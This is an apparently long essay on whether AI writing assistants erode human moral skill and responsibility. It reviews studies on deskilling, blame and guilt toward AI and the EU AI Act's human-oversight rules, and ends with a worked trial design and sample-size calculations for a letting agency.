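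Suppose Farrow finds out that he gave Odell a false reason, and asks the assistant to write a sincere apology to a disappointed applicant. The draft regrets her disappointment and thanks her for her patience, but it doesn't mention the false reason because he left that out of his request. He knows he owes her the truth, but the draft is warm and complete, and an awkward admission would spoil it. If he had written the apology himself, he would have had to decide what he was apologising for. But a shy or grieving person, or someone writing in a second language, might send nothing without help, and a condolence letter that an assistant has polished can be better than silence.

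To test the effect on senders, an investigator could describe a wrong to all participants in the same words and ask them to apologise for it. Some would write unaided, some would get a finished draft, and some would have to list what they did wrong before the assistant wrote anything. The investigator would then score each message on whether it names the wrong and offers to put it right. Cheng and colleagues scored letters similarly, counting apologies and admissions of fault. If finished drafts produce fewer admissions even among people who could have stated the wrong themselves, convenience is the likely reason.

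Recipients' reactions need a separate test, because they may depend on the text or on what recipients know about its origin. The investigator can show people the same apology and tell some that the sender wrote it, some that an assistant wrote it from a one-line request, and some that the sender listed his faults and the assistant helped with the wording. Any difference in how forgiving the groups are must then come from what they were told about the sender's effort. If the third group is nearly as forgiving as the first, recipients care more about the thought the sender put into an apology than about who worded it.

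Existing evidence on how recipients react is indirect. The players who distrusted ChatGPT in Dvorak and colleagues' games weren't reading apologies, and the Claude users who regretted its drafts were senders. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026) summarises a Guardian report of one extreme example. A police officer gave an AI system the transcript of a mother's interviews and asked it for the most "tear-jerking" victim statement possible. Appeal judges said that no officer should ever prepare a statement like this. They were assessing evidence, though, and a friend who receives a condolence letter might be more forgiving. The friend will often never find out that AI wrote the letter, so the sender risks little by using it to save effort.

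### The argument for moral deskilling

So far these are single occasions. The longer-term worry is moral deskilling, an idea that Green took from the philosopher Shannon Vallor. She borrowed the term from debates about factory work, in which machines made the skills of artisans and machinists less valuable. Vallor (2014), in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age*, applies it to character, using examples such as automated weapons and social robots. Reduced to its steps, the argument runs:

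1. People gain and keep moral skill through practice.
2. Automation removes occasions for practice.
3. Nothing else replaces those occasions.
4. So moral skill declines.

The first step is plausible for some moral abilities. Green compares them with flying skills. Airlines leave the dull parts of a flight to the autopilot but have pilots handle take-off and landing, so that the pilots keep the skills they would need in an emergency. People might well get worse at noticing a lie in a polite sentence, or at telling someone an unwelcome truth, though few will forget that lying is wrong.

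Practice also needs feedback to teach anything. A pilot knows at once when a landing is rough, but Farrow seldom hears from the people he turns down. He could have written dishonest refusals by hand for twenty years and learned nothing about honesty. If so, he loses a habit but very little training when an assistant takes over the letters.

The second step depends on what people did before. The assistant has taken away forty small judgements a day if Farrow used to think of a reason for every applicant, but none if he used to send everyone the same printed letter. An assistant can also create occasions for judgement, since somebody has to write its instructions and check its work. But it may remove conversations in which people used to test their views. In the University of Melbourne's survey, half the workers said they used AI instead of collaborating with colleagues.

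The usual objection is to the third step, on the grounds that when machines handle routine matters, people can give their attention to harder ones. Green points out that specialisation has always made people lose some skills, such as farming, while freeing them for more complex work, and he asks whether AI could likewise free us to concentrate on problems such as hunger and peace. Vallor herself accepts that technology could improve moral skill, though she thinks market and cultural forces aren't pushing that way. In *AI and the Automation of Wisdom* she doubts that automation will still eventually open new fields for human expertise under present conditions, because machines can now supply something that looks like expertise in those fields too.

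The reply holds only if people spend the time they save on harder questions and can handle those questions without having practised on easier ones. De Fine Licht cites research by Ranganathan and Ye which found that AI often makes work more intense, so an agency might use Farrow's free hour to give him another hundred applicants. A trainee who has never had to explain a refusal probably isn't ready to hear difficult complaints all day, though an experienced agent may be.

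None of this shows that moral skill is declining. The *TWCF Project Description*, from a research project at the Australian National University, treats as an open question whether automating moral decisions weakens the skill of making them.

### Fifteen minutes with an assistant

The closest causal evidence comes from three randomised trials with 1,222 Americans. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) gave some participants a GPT-5 assistant while they worked on fractions or reading questions. The assistant already had the answers, so participants could get one by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more questions. A control group worked without AI throughout. Everyone could skip questions, and neither skipping nor a wrong answer affected their pay.

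| Trial | Solved, after using AI | Solved, control | Skipped, after using AI | Skipped, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: fractions (305 people analysed) | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Second: fractions (585) | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Third: reading (168) | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial exaggerates the effect. The researchers excluded people who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but weak participants with an assistant could pass by copying its answers. The second trial fixed this by testing participants before anyone had AI, and the gap in correct answers shrank from 17 percentage points to 6. The difference in skipping was no longer statistically reliable. The reading trial again found reliable differences on both measures.

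In the second trial, 61% of those with the assistant said they had mainly used it to get answers. They later solved 65% of the questions and skipped 13%. Those who had asked for hints solved 76% and skipped 5%, much like the control group. This fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but people chose how to use the assistant. Those who said they hadn't used it at all solved 89%, compared with 77% in the control group, although neither group had AI help. Some of the gaps must therefore reflect who made each choice, even though all the groups had started with similar scores.

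The trials don't clearly show a loss of skill either. The control group had just practised on a dozen problems, and the others may only have lacked that practice. Some may also have skipped questions because they were annoyed at losing a useful tool. The control group also lost a sidebar in the last two trials, but that sidebar had held only old solutions or general tips, which few people would miss.

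Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after sessions of about 15 minutes, and they acknowledge that they don't know whether the effects last or grow with daily use. The main limitation is that the trials measured arithmetic and reading rather than moral skill, and skipping a fraction problem harms nobody else. Farrow might try harder knowing that a real applicant will believe his letter, or he might find an honest refusal more unpleasant than any fraction and avoid it sooner.

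The researchers' explanation for the skipping is still relevant to convenience. They suggest that instant answers change people's idea of how long a task should take, so unaided work feels like more effort and asking the assistant becomes more attractive the next time. If that happens with refusals, Farrow could become less willing to correct a false reason without getting any worse at spotting one. His finished letters would not show whether he had lost the skill or become more reluctant to make the effort.

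### A year-long test

A study would have to follow people for months to settle this. According to Žnidarič and colleagues, research on digital technology and cognition consists mostly of studies that measure around a hundred people only once.

One design would randomly assign forty letting offices to three ways of working for a year. In some offices, the assistant writes the whole refusal, including the reason. In others, the agent types the reason and the assistant writes the rest. In the remaining offices, agents write refusals themselves. Assigning whole offices is safer than assigning individuals, because agents who sit together copy each other's habits. The study should include both trainees and experienced agents, since trainees may fail to acquire a skill that experienced agents could lose.

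At the start and after three, six and twelve months, all the agents would work for a morning without the assistant, on fresh cases of equal difficulty. Some letters would contain false reasons with no note beside them, which agents could correct with one click. These would test whether agents notice the errors. Other letters would have the note but require the four-minute form, to test whether agents are willing to make the effort. A few cases with one changed fact would test their judgement. Each round of results would be compared with those from the offices that had no assistant, because everyone may improve at the tests or tire of them.

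| Result in offices where the assistant writes everything | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Agents catch fewer unmarked lies but still correct marked ones | They have lost skill at noticing |
| Agents catch as many unmarked lies but correct fewer marked ones when it takes four minutes | They have become less willing to make the effort |
| Experienced agents hold steady but trainees improve less than elsewhere | Trainees aren't learning the skill |
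| Nothing differs from the other offices | A year of this use does little harm |

The study should also record what agents do with the time they save, because the reply about harder questions depends on it. At the end, agents who relied on the assistant could write their own reasons for a month and take the tests again. If their scores recovered quickly, the loss would be much less worrying. The study would be expensive, and offices would drop out or change their software halfway through. It would cover only one kind of moral skill in one trade.

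### How moral AI could reduce its own demand

Moral conduct could also decline without anyone losing skill. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (Ao and Wu, November 2026) presents a theoretical model of a population in which some people are selfish and others are willing to cooperate if they expect the same in return. Strangers meet in pairs, and each person acts through an AI system. A "moral AI" can only cooperate, while an unconstrained one leaves the choice to its user. Each person can see which kind the other has chosen.

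Suppose two people who cooperate get 3 points each and two who don't get 1 each. If only one cooperates, that person gets 0 and the other gets 5. These payoffs are invented, but they fit the model. If a cooperative person also values mutual cooperation itself as much as 3 extra points, she will cooperate only when she thinks there is at least an even chance that the other person will. In a mostly selfish population without moral AI, cooperative people therefore don't cooperate either, and everybody gets 1.

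Moral AI lets some cooperative people commit to cooperating, so that others like them can safely cooperate too. But selfish people can also see the commitment, and they collect 5 points from anyone who has made it. In the model, types of people who earn more become more common over time. The cooperative share of the population therefore shrinks, and demand for moral AI falls with it until nobody chooses it.

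In the model, each person's preferences stay fixed during an interaction, and nobody loses the ability to judge. Only the mix of people changes, which Ao and Wu distinguish from an erosion of moral preferences within a person. More practice at judging would therefore not help the people in the model, but letting them refuse to deal with users of unconstrained AI could protect them. Under that rule, one possible outcome is that everyone adopts moral AI and selfish people lose their advantage, but other outcomes still favour selfish people.

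The model contains no data, and its result depends on the assumption that higher earnings spread selfishness. It does suggest that a letting agency could look for landlords who leave because its assistant refuses to invent reasons, and who move to a faster rival whose assistant will. If this happens, honest refusals could become rarer across the trade even though every agent can still recognise a lie.

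## Testing whether people take responsibility afterwards

Odell writes to the letting agency to ask why it turned her down. Farrow finds the refusal and sees that the reason it gives is false. He could admit this and offer her a viewing of the next flat. Or he could reply that the system scored her low, which is accurate but leaves out that he never opened her file.

Studies of this last stage use the word "responsibility" for several different things. In *Held responsible, yet mere tools*, Dolan (2023) reports on research in which people gave AI driving assistants a share of the responsibility but still saw them mainly as tools. The findings seem less paradoxical if some participants meant only that the assistant had helped cause the outcome.

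### Four meanings of responsibility

In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) take two conditions for being responsible from the philosophical literature. The person must have caused or contributed to the harm, and must have understood the situation well enough to see how to prevent it. A questionnaire can't establish either, so an investigator needs to find out which files Farrow could open, how long he had, and whether he could change the letter.

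Researchers measure how responsible people feel by asking them to rate their own responsibility or guilt. They measure blame from others with similar ratings, by having people divide responsibility between several parties, or by letting people pay to punish someone. People make amends by doing things such as admitting the mistake, correcting it or compensating the person harmed. The best way to measure this is to observe what people do, but most studies ask only what they would do.

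Any of these can occur without the others. Farrow may feel guilty about Odell for weeks and never write to her. He may apologise because his manager insists, while privately blaming the software. If the agency had ordered a trainee to approve letters without opening files, Odell might blame the trainee for a practice the manager chose.

### The responsibility gap and the moral crumple zone

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that autonomous machines create a responsibility gap. *Responsibility gaps and self-interest bias* (Dong and Bocian, 2023) describes this as a situation where a machine causes harm that its makers and operators could neither control nor predict, so nobody can fairly be blamed. Suppose the agency's assistant learns from past lettings to rate applicants from one part of town lower, and no reasonable check would have revealed this. Those applicants have been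 treated unjustly, but perhaps nobody deserves blame for it.

Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist and whether they would be bad. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes allocating responsibility according to "prerequisite control" and the benefits people expected for themselves. Under a rule like this, the agency might have to answer for the assistant because the agency chose to use it and hoped to save money.

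The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described a different problem, which she called the moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

Matthias's claim is about who deserves blame, while Elish's is about who gets it, so both can be true of one case. If nobody could have foreseen the assistant's bias and the agency dismisses Farrow over it, there is a gap and he is the crumple zone. Deciding in advance who will compensate the applicants addresses the gap, but the agency would still need to give Farrow real control or not blame him.

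Neither idea fits Odell's refusal, because Farrow could have read her file and changed the letter. When he tells her that the system scored her low, he is treating an ordinary failure to check as a responsibility gap. An investigator therefore has to find out what a person could have known and changed before deciding whether that person feels too little responsibility or others blame them too much.

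### Feeling responsible without control

Faas and colleagues tested how much choice people need to feel responsible. They had 274 people supervise a delivery drone in ten short videos. In each video the drone got into difficulty, for example because of bad weather, and the supervisor had seven seconds to choose an action. The screen always showed six actions, but a simulated AI system greyed out some that it classed as unsafe. Depending on the group, participants had six, four, two or one left to choose from. They could also reject every action, but did so in fewer than 2% of decisions.

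People with only one available action felt less responsible than those in each of the groups with two, four or six. They also felt that they knew less and had done less to cause the crash. Felt responsibility did not differ reliably among the other three groups. Limiting people to one action was also the only restriction that reliably improved accuracy, which made the drone safer.

That feeling may have been correct, because someone who can press only one button is responsible for little. The feelings of the other groups are harder to justify. The researchers had arranged for every action on the tenth flight to cause a crash, so even a supervisor with six options could not have saved the drone. People answered the questionnaire after all ten flights, so they may have been thinking of earlier flights they could have saved. Still, the result suggests that people can feel responsible for an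 outcome because they had a choice, even if the choice made no difference.

Faas and colleagues warn that designers could exploit this by offering pseudo-choices. The letting agency could add a "reject" button beside "approve" but give Farrow too little time to read the letters. He might then feel more responsible but be no better able to prevent a false refusal.

The experiment doesn't show clearly whether people who felt less responsible held the AI more responsible instead. According to the paper's abstract, judgements of the AI did not differ between groups, but the results include a reliable difference between the one-action and six-action groups. Judgements of the AI's developer did not differ between groups.

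### Guilt about a machine's mistake

People may also feel less need to correct a mistake when a machine made it. Giroux, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Declined Guilt*, asked 128 people to imagine a restaurant bill with an error in their favour. On a seven-point scale, their willingness to give up the gain averaged 5.00 if a waitress had made the error and 4.12 if an AI system had.

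In a second experiment, 303 people imagined getting home from a shop and finding they had paid $1.69 for an item priced at $16.90. The table shows their average ratings, again out of seven.

| Who or what handled the checkout | Willingness to report the error | Guilt if they did not |
|---|---|---|
| Cashier | 5.60 | 5.52 |
| AI system | 5.03 | 5.10 |
| Self-checkout machine | 4.48 | 4.83 |

The difference in guilt between the AI system and the self-checkout machine could easily be due to chance, but the other differences between rows were statistically reliable. Participants thought the shop was about equally likely to discover the error in all three cases, so fear of getting caught probably doesn't explain the results.

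Giroux and colleagues conclude that people are less likely to report a machine's error than a cashier's because they feel less guilty about keeping the money. But participants rated their guilt just after saying what they would do, so those who meant to keep the money had a reason to play down their guilt. Some may also have worried that the cashier would have to make up the shortfall.

These people hadn't made the mistake, and nobody had to return any money. In a closer test of amends, the investigator would show Farrow a false refusal he had approved and tell him truthfully whether he, a colleague or the assistant had drafted it. The investigator would record whether he corrects it and what he tells the applicant, then ask how responsible he feels. If he corrects fewer of the assistant's letters, who drafted the letter affects what he does as well as how he feels. Other evidence on amends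 also concerns intentions. For example, people were less willing to repair a conflict after sycophantic advice.

In a third experiment by Giroux and colleagues, people who thought of AI as more human were somewhat more willing to report its error, although this accounted for less than 5% of the variation in willingness. The researchers advise shops to make their machines seem more human, but this may have a drawback, because people also blame a machine more when it seems to have a mind.

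### Who gets the blame

Joo (2024), in *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, gave 101 people a story about an AI system that showed violent videos to a three-year-old. For some participants, the story described the system as being called Tony, aware of its situation and fond of playing the guitar. Participants divided 100% of the responsibility between the AI and four human parties. They assigned 10.2% to Tony, compared with 5.8% to the system without a personality. The company's share was 23.2% in the Tony version and 29.5% in the other.

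The method encourages this apparent scapegoating, because when shares have to add up to 100%, any extra blame for the AI must come from somebody else. In another of Joo's experiments, 163 people rated each party separately. An AI with a name and hobbies again got more blame, but the company and the programmers got no less. The evidence for the company's smaller share was also weak, because the drop was only just significant in a test that looked for a change in one direction. The finding that people blame a humanlike AI more is better supported than the idea that they then excuse the company.

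In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?*, Leib, Köbis and Soraperra (2025) let people pay to punish someone, whereas blaming someone in a questionnaire is free. Decision-makers could keep 100 points, or keep 60 and give 40 to a scheme that offsets carbon emissions. Some first read advice from GPT-4 or a person. A separate group of 633 Americans could then spend up to 20 of their own points on punishment, and each point they spent took three from the decision-maker. Decision-makers who kept all 100 points without reading advice received an average punishment of 5.41 points. The table shows the averages for those who kept all 100 after reading advice.

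| What the advice recommended | Advice from AI | Advice from a person |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Share with the charity | 6.03 | 6.21 |

Bad advice reduced selfish people's punishment by about a fifth, and ignoring good advice counted against them. Whether the advice came from an AI system or a person made no reliable difference. On this evidence, Farrow would gain as much by telling Odell that a colleague had advised him badly as by blaming the assistant. The participants knew what the advice recommended but never saw its wording. They also could not punish the adviser, and might have treated the two sources differently if they could.

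Other research suggests that working with an AI system can increase the blame a person gets. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams* (Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 1,801 people. Participants read about a two-member team at a bank that had handled loan applications badly, in some versions by discriminating against applicants. An investigation found the team at fault but did not establish which member had made the mistake. Participants then divided responsibility on a scale from 0 to 100, where higher numbers meant more responsibility for a particular human employee. They gave that employee 7 to 14 points more when the other member was an AI system than when it was human.

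The effect was about as large for a filing error as for falsified financial information. Nyilasy and colleagues suggest that people saw the AI as less free to act on its own, and differences in perceived freedom statistically accounted for part of the effect. They did not register their hypotheses and analyses in advance, which makes the results somewhat less secure, but the pattern appeared in all four experiments.

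The researchers consider an even split the right answer because nothing in the story singled out either member. That is debatable, since if software can't bear moral responsibility, the human must bear all of the team's. The results don't demonstrate a moral crumple zone, because the story didn't say how much control the employee had. To test for one, an investigator could tell some participants that the employee could overrule the AI and others that she couldn't, and ask both groups to rate the responsibility of the bank and the software company too. If both groups blamed her equally, the second would be blaming her for something she couldn't control.

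### Judging oneself and judging others

People may use AI to excuse themselves while onlookers hold the human responsible, which would reconcile these findings. Dong and Bocian's second experiment offers some support. Of the 587 participants, about half judged an equal split of $10. The others judged an $8 to $2 split, after an AI adviser called Delphi had described such a split as ethical or unethical. Some imagined that they had made the split themselves, and others imagined that someone called Riley had. Ratings ran from −50 (very bad, or a lot of blame) to 50.

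| What Delphi called the split | Participant made it | Riley made it |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical | −11.6 | −20.8 |
| Unethical | −18.2 | −12.9 |

People were about 9 points more lenient with themselves than with Riley when Delphi had approved, and harder on themselves when it had disapproved. Dong and Bocian infer that people excuse themselves when they can pass some of the responsibility to the AI.

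But much of the gap in the first row arises because people judged Riley more severely when Delphi had approved the split. In Leib and colleagues' study, by contrast, participants punished selfish people less if those people had been advised to be selfish. Dong and Bocian didn't test a human adviser, so a friend's approval might have had the same effect as Delphi's. Their participants also only imagined making the split, and people who have kept the money may judge themselves differently.

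In their fourth experiment, Nyilasy and colleagues tested whether people judge their own responsibility differently from someone else's. Half of the 601 participants imagined that they belonged to the bank's team, while the others read about an employee called Jo. The table shows how much responsibility participants assigned to themselves or to Jo.

| Who they judged | Teamed with AI | Teamed with a person |
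|---|---|---|
| Themselves | 55.6 | 45.3 |
| Jo | 64.1 | 55.1 |

People assigned themselves 8 to 10 points less responsibility than they assigned Jo, whoever the teammate was. Having an AI teammate raised the human's share by about the same amount in both rows. So whether people were judging themselves or Jo affected how much responsibility they assigned, but it doesn't explain why an AI teammate increased it.

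The conflict is smaller than it seems, because the experiments made different comparisons. Faas and colleagues varied how much choice people had, and Joo varied how human the AI seemed, but neither replaced the AI with a person. Leib and colleagues did, and when they asked about responsibility rather than punishment, they found an effect in the same direction as Nyilasy's. People held selfish decision-makers slightly more responsible for following an AI system's advice than for following a person's, by about 2 points out of 100. An AI system can therefore partly excuse someone compared with acting alone, but less than another person would.

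If Farrow's manager wants to know whether staff blame the assistant to avoid responsibility, she should compare them with staff who could blame a colleague. She should also ask separately about the responsibility of the agency and of the software company, because a single scale running from Farrow to the assistant leaves out everyone who decided how he would work.

### Rules that rely on a human reviewer

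Many rules for AI rely on a person to catch its mistakes. For example, Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to filter job applications, so that people can oversee them effectively. Article 14 is currently due to apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for systems that count as high-risk under Annex I, which covers certain regulated products.

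According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the Act requires that reviewers be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to understand the system's abilities and limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. These requirements partly match the two conditions for being responsible, because a reviewer who understands the output and can reverse it has both knowledge and control.

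Whether a recruiter can correct an AI system's decisions in practice depends on her workload. If she has twenty seconds for each applicant the system rejects, she has a button to reverse the rejection but no time to work out when to use it. Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets no minimum time per case. Asking her whether she feels responsible would be a poor check, because people can feel responsible even when their choice makes no difference. A better check is to include applications that the system is known to have wrongly rejected and count how many she reinstates at her normal pace.

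Awareness of automation bias is also a weak safeguard, since earlier research found that neither training nor instructions prevent it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) examines the legal consequences of naming the bias in the Act, and points to an uneven division of responsibility for reducing it between the companies that provide AI systems and the organisations that use them. The employer has a large influence on the bias because it sets the recruiter's targets and therefore how much time she has, which a warning from the software company can't change.

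Article 14 does not make the reviewer personally liable for the system's errors, but Nyilasy's results suggest that people will tend to blame her if an error is discovered and nobody can tell how it happened. The employer can make this less likely by recording beforehand who chose the system, who set her workload and which decisions she can actually change. If she then fails the seeded test for lack of time, the record would identify who set her workload.

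The employer also needs to decide who makes amends. Article 14 requires that a reviewer can reverse an output, but it doesn't require anyone to go back to the people earlier errors harmed. If the recruiter discovers in June that the system has been rejecting applicants with career gaps, she can reverse its rejections of people who apply from then on. Somebody still has to find the people it rejected in May, tell them what happened and reconsider them for any jobs that are still open.

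## Designing a study for one workplace: a worked example

The manager of the letting agency has received Odell's complaint and wants to know whether the false reason in Odell's rejection letter was a rare slip or whether the assistant has made such reasons common. She asks an outside investigator to find out. The agency has forty agents, who each turn down about forty applicants a day. All figures for the agency are invented.

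### The question and the standard

Whether the assistant makes the staff less ethical is too broad a question for any trial to settle, so the investigator uses the map of the agency's work to find narrower ones. The sorting instruction affects the most applicants, but an agent writes it only once for each flat, so a short trial would yield few observations. Refusals are a better place to start because agents send hundreds of them and the investigator can check the stated reasons against the file. The investigator asks how often agents give applicants the true reason when a false one is readily available, whether the assistant makes this less common, and at which stage agents go wrong.

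Agreed norms is the best of the four standards of failure for this question. Six experienced agents from other firms judge each test case, and the investigator drops any case on which they disagree, such as one where the true reason would reveal a neighbour's illness. The investigator also decides in advance that an agent acts rightly if the letter he sends gives the true reason. Deleting a false reason isn't enough, because the agency requires every refusal to give a reason.

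The share of test cases in which that happens is the trial's main outcome. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), a set of 33 guidelines for experiments that give randomly chosen people access to AI, recommends naming a single main outcome and registering the plan before collecting data. Otherwise, an investigator who also recorded reading times, comments and complaints could report whichever measure differs most between the groups.

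### Building the cases

The investigator puts the false reasons in the landlord's notes, because agents who write their own letters would have none to catch if they appeared only in the assistant's drafts. Every case has an application, the landlord's emails and a short note suggesting a reason for the refusal. The emails support the note in ordinary cases and contradict it in seeded ones. For example, the note says that the landlord preferred someone with a stronger rental history, while the emails show that he chose the applicant who could move in that week.

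The trial lasts ten working days, so each agent handles about 400 refusals. Twenty of them are seeded cases, spread irregularly so that some days have none and others have four. Another ten letters give a wrong date for the return of a deposit, which shows whether agents catch ordinary mistakes. The applicants in these thirty cases are fictitious, and any email sent to them goes to the investigator.

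### Three ways of writing the same letter

The investigator randomly assigns agents to three groups. All three groups use the same screen, which has the same files and a standard letter with a space for the reason.

| Group | Who fills in the reason |
|---|---|
| No AI | The agent, working from the landlord's note |
| AI | The assistant, working from the note; the agent checks and sends |
| Human assistant | A colleague, working from the note; the agent checks and sends |

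The screen should stay the same for every group because a clearer layout could improve one group's results without any help from AI. The labels should also be true, so the assistant and the colleague each draft a reason for every seeded case, and the investigator keeps only the cases in which both drafts repeat the false reason.

Comparing the AI group with the no-AI group shows what the agency gains or loses by using the assistant. It can't show whether AI itself causes the difference, because any finished draft might make people less careful. The human-assistant group tests for that. If its members miss as many false reasons as the AI group does, giving the drafting to a trainee wouldn't help. This could happen, because the military cadets who got moral advice from a robot changed their answers about as often as those who got it from a person.

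A small trial can easily miss a real difference, so the investigator has to decide beforehand how close two results must be to count as the same. Tossell and colleagues did this with the cadets, treating any difference below 0.75 on their five-point scale as too small to matter. The agency might set its threshold at ten percentage points.

Before assigning anyone, the investigator records how long each agent has worked in lettings and how much they use AI, then randomises newcomers and experienced agents separately. With only forty agents, chance could otherwise put most of the newcomers in one group. Having every agent work in all three ways would require fewer people, but an agent who caught a false reason on Monday might still be looking for false reasons on Thursday, when working in a different way.

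Agents in the no-AI group may use AI anyway. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI in chemistry and biology, warns that people in such groups can turn to commercial tools "after hours" or meet AI in a search engine. A letting agent could paste the landlord's note into an AI app on his phone. The investigator can check the office computers' logs and ask agents at the end whether they used AI on their phones, but he should keep those who did in the no-AI group for the main comparison. People who break the rule to save time probably differ from those who don't, so removing them would undo the randomisation.

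### Measuring each stage

| Stage | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Noticing | The agent changes or queries the reason, presses "not sure", leaves a comment, or later describes the problem before anyone points to it |
| Judging | The agent says that the applicant should get the true reason |
| Acting | The letter he sends gives it |
| Answering | When the applicant asks why she was turned down, he corrects the false reason |

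The "not sure" button and the comment box appear on every letter. The investigator asks about judging only on the last afternoon, and starts with an open question about whether any letters bothered the agent. For the fourth stage, some invented applicants receive a false reason and write to ask about it. Their enquiries arrive after the last seeded case, because an earlier one would put the agent on his guard.

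Noticing is the hardest stage to measure. An agent who noticed that a reason was false, said nothing and later forgot will look exactly like one who never noticed. The trial will therefore tend to count some failures to act as failures to notice.

### Where the loss occurs

Someone who corrects a false reason deliberately has to pass through three stages, so their probabilities multiply:

P(right action) = P(notice) × P(judge rightly | notice) × P(act | judged rightly)

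The vertical bar means "among the cases where". If agents notice 80 false reasons and judge 72 of those cases correctly, the second probability is 72/80, or 0.90. The formula leaves out answering for the result because that happens after the letter is sent, so the investigator reports it separately.

The table shows the invented results for every 100 seeded cases.

| | No AI | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Agent notices the false reason | 80 | 50 |
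| Agent also judges the case rightly | 72 | 45 |
| Agent also sends the true reason | 65 | 36 |

Without AI, the calculation is 0.80 × 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.648. With AI, it is 0.50 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.36. Agents who have noticed a problem judge it equally well in both groups, so the loss comes from agents noticing fewer problems and acting less often on those they notice.

Subtraction gives no single answer about how much each contributes. Suppose the agency first restored noticing in the AI group to 0.80. The share of true reasons would rise from 0.36 to 0.576, which is 75% of the gap. If it restored acting first and noticing second, noticing would account for 84% of the gap. Logarithms avoid this dependence on order, because they turn multiplication into addition:

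ln(0.36 / 0.648) = ln(0.50 / 0.80) + ln(0.90 / 0.90) + ln(0.80 / 0.90)

−0.588 = −0.470 + 0 − 0.118

Noticing accounts for 0.470/0.588, or about 80%, of the loss, and acting accounts for the other 20%. The agency should therefore start with noticing, though these percentages measure proportional losses, not the cost of repairing each stage.

The same method works on real results. In their first round of tasks, the programmers in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues recognised 11 of 36 silent defects and fixed 9 of them. In the second round, after seeing how they had done, they recognised 19 of 35 and fixed 17. The share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%, and the share of recognised defects they fixed rose from 82% to 89%. On a logarithmic scale, better recognition accounts for about 87% of the overall improvement. The programmers had become better at choosing what to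 check and at understanding what they found. They checked about as often as before, going beyond the required check in about 92% of tasks in the first round and 91% in the second.

Some people do the right thing without passing through the stages. For example, an agent who habitually retypes the reason from his own memory of the case can remove a lie he never noticed. The investigator should count these cases separately, because including them in the formula would make the agent look more observant than he is.

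The results for the later stages also need caution, because randomisation makes the groups comparable at the start, but the cases that agents notice may differ between groups. If the AI group noticed only the most blatant lies, its 50 cases would be easier to judge, and perhaps harder to ignore, than the other group's 80. The figures of 0.90 and 0.80 could then make the AI group's judgement and willingness to act look better than they are. The 80% is a reason to suspect noticing, but a further trial has to confirm it.

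### How many agents the trial needs

Two settings determine how much evidence the trial has to collect. Significance of 5% means that, if the assistant made no difference, a trial like this would still appear to find one about 5 times in 100. Power of 80% means that, if the assistant really lowered the share of true reasons from 0.648 to 0.36, the trial would detect the drop 80 times in 100. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the formula for comparing two such shares, p₁ and p₂:

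cases per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. With proportions of 0.648 and 0.36, the result is about 43 cases per group.

That would be enough if 43 different agents handled one case each. But twenty cases from the same agent tell the investigator less than twenty cases from different agents, because careful people tend to be careful throughout. The within-person correlation measures this similarity. It is 0 if knowing how an agent handled one case reveals nothing about the next, and 1 if each agent handles every case the same way. The investigator assumes 0.2. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity increases the number of cases needed:

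design effect = 1 + (cases per person − 1) × correlation = 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8

The trial therefore needs about 43.4 × 4.8 = 208 cases per group. At twenty cases per agent, each group needs 10.4 agents, which rounds up to 11.

Eleven agents per group is the minimum. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, this design effect assumes that every cluster has the same number of cases. A cluster is one agent's set of letters, so an agent who takes a week off breaks the assumption. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises care with the method in small samples, and suggests adding clusters or simulating the trial to check its power. The agency can put 13 agents in each group, which uses 39 of its 40.

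The calculation also depends heavily on the size of the real difference, as the next table shows. Its last column uses the stricter 0.5% significance level that the guidelines for AI trials recommend for new claims.

| True share with AI (0.648 without) | Agents per group at 5% | Agents per group at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 11 | 18 |
| 0.504 | 44 | 74 |
| 0.55 | 94 | 159 |

If agents with the assistant really sent the true reason in 55% of seeded cases, the trial would need 94 agents in each of its three groups, or 282 in total, so the agency would have to find other firms to join it. The middle row assumes half the expected difference, which is sensible to plan for because the guidelines report that repeat studies in the social and behavioural sciences typically find effects less than half the size of the originals. Naqvi and colleagues warn against basing a trial's size on the effect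 seen in a small pilot, for much the same reason. A pilot is more useful for estimating how many agents will drop out and how similar each agent's results are.

Even a trial that detects the large drop will measure it imprecisely. With 11 agents per group, a measured difference of 29 percentage points would have a 95% confidence interval from about 9 to 48. The manager could conclude that the assistant makes things worse, but she couldn't tell whether the damage was modest or severe. She also couldn't conclude that the AI and human-assistant groups were within ten points of each other, because that comparison has a margin of error of about 20 points either way.

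### How the results could mislead

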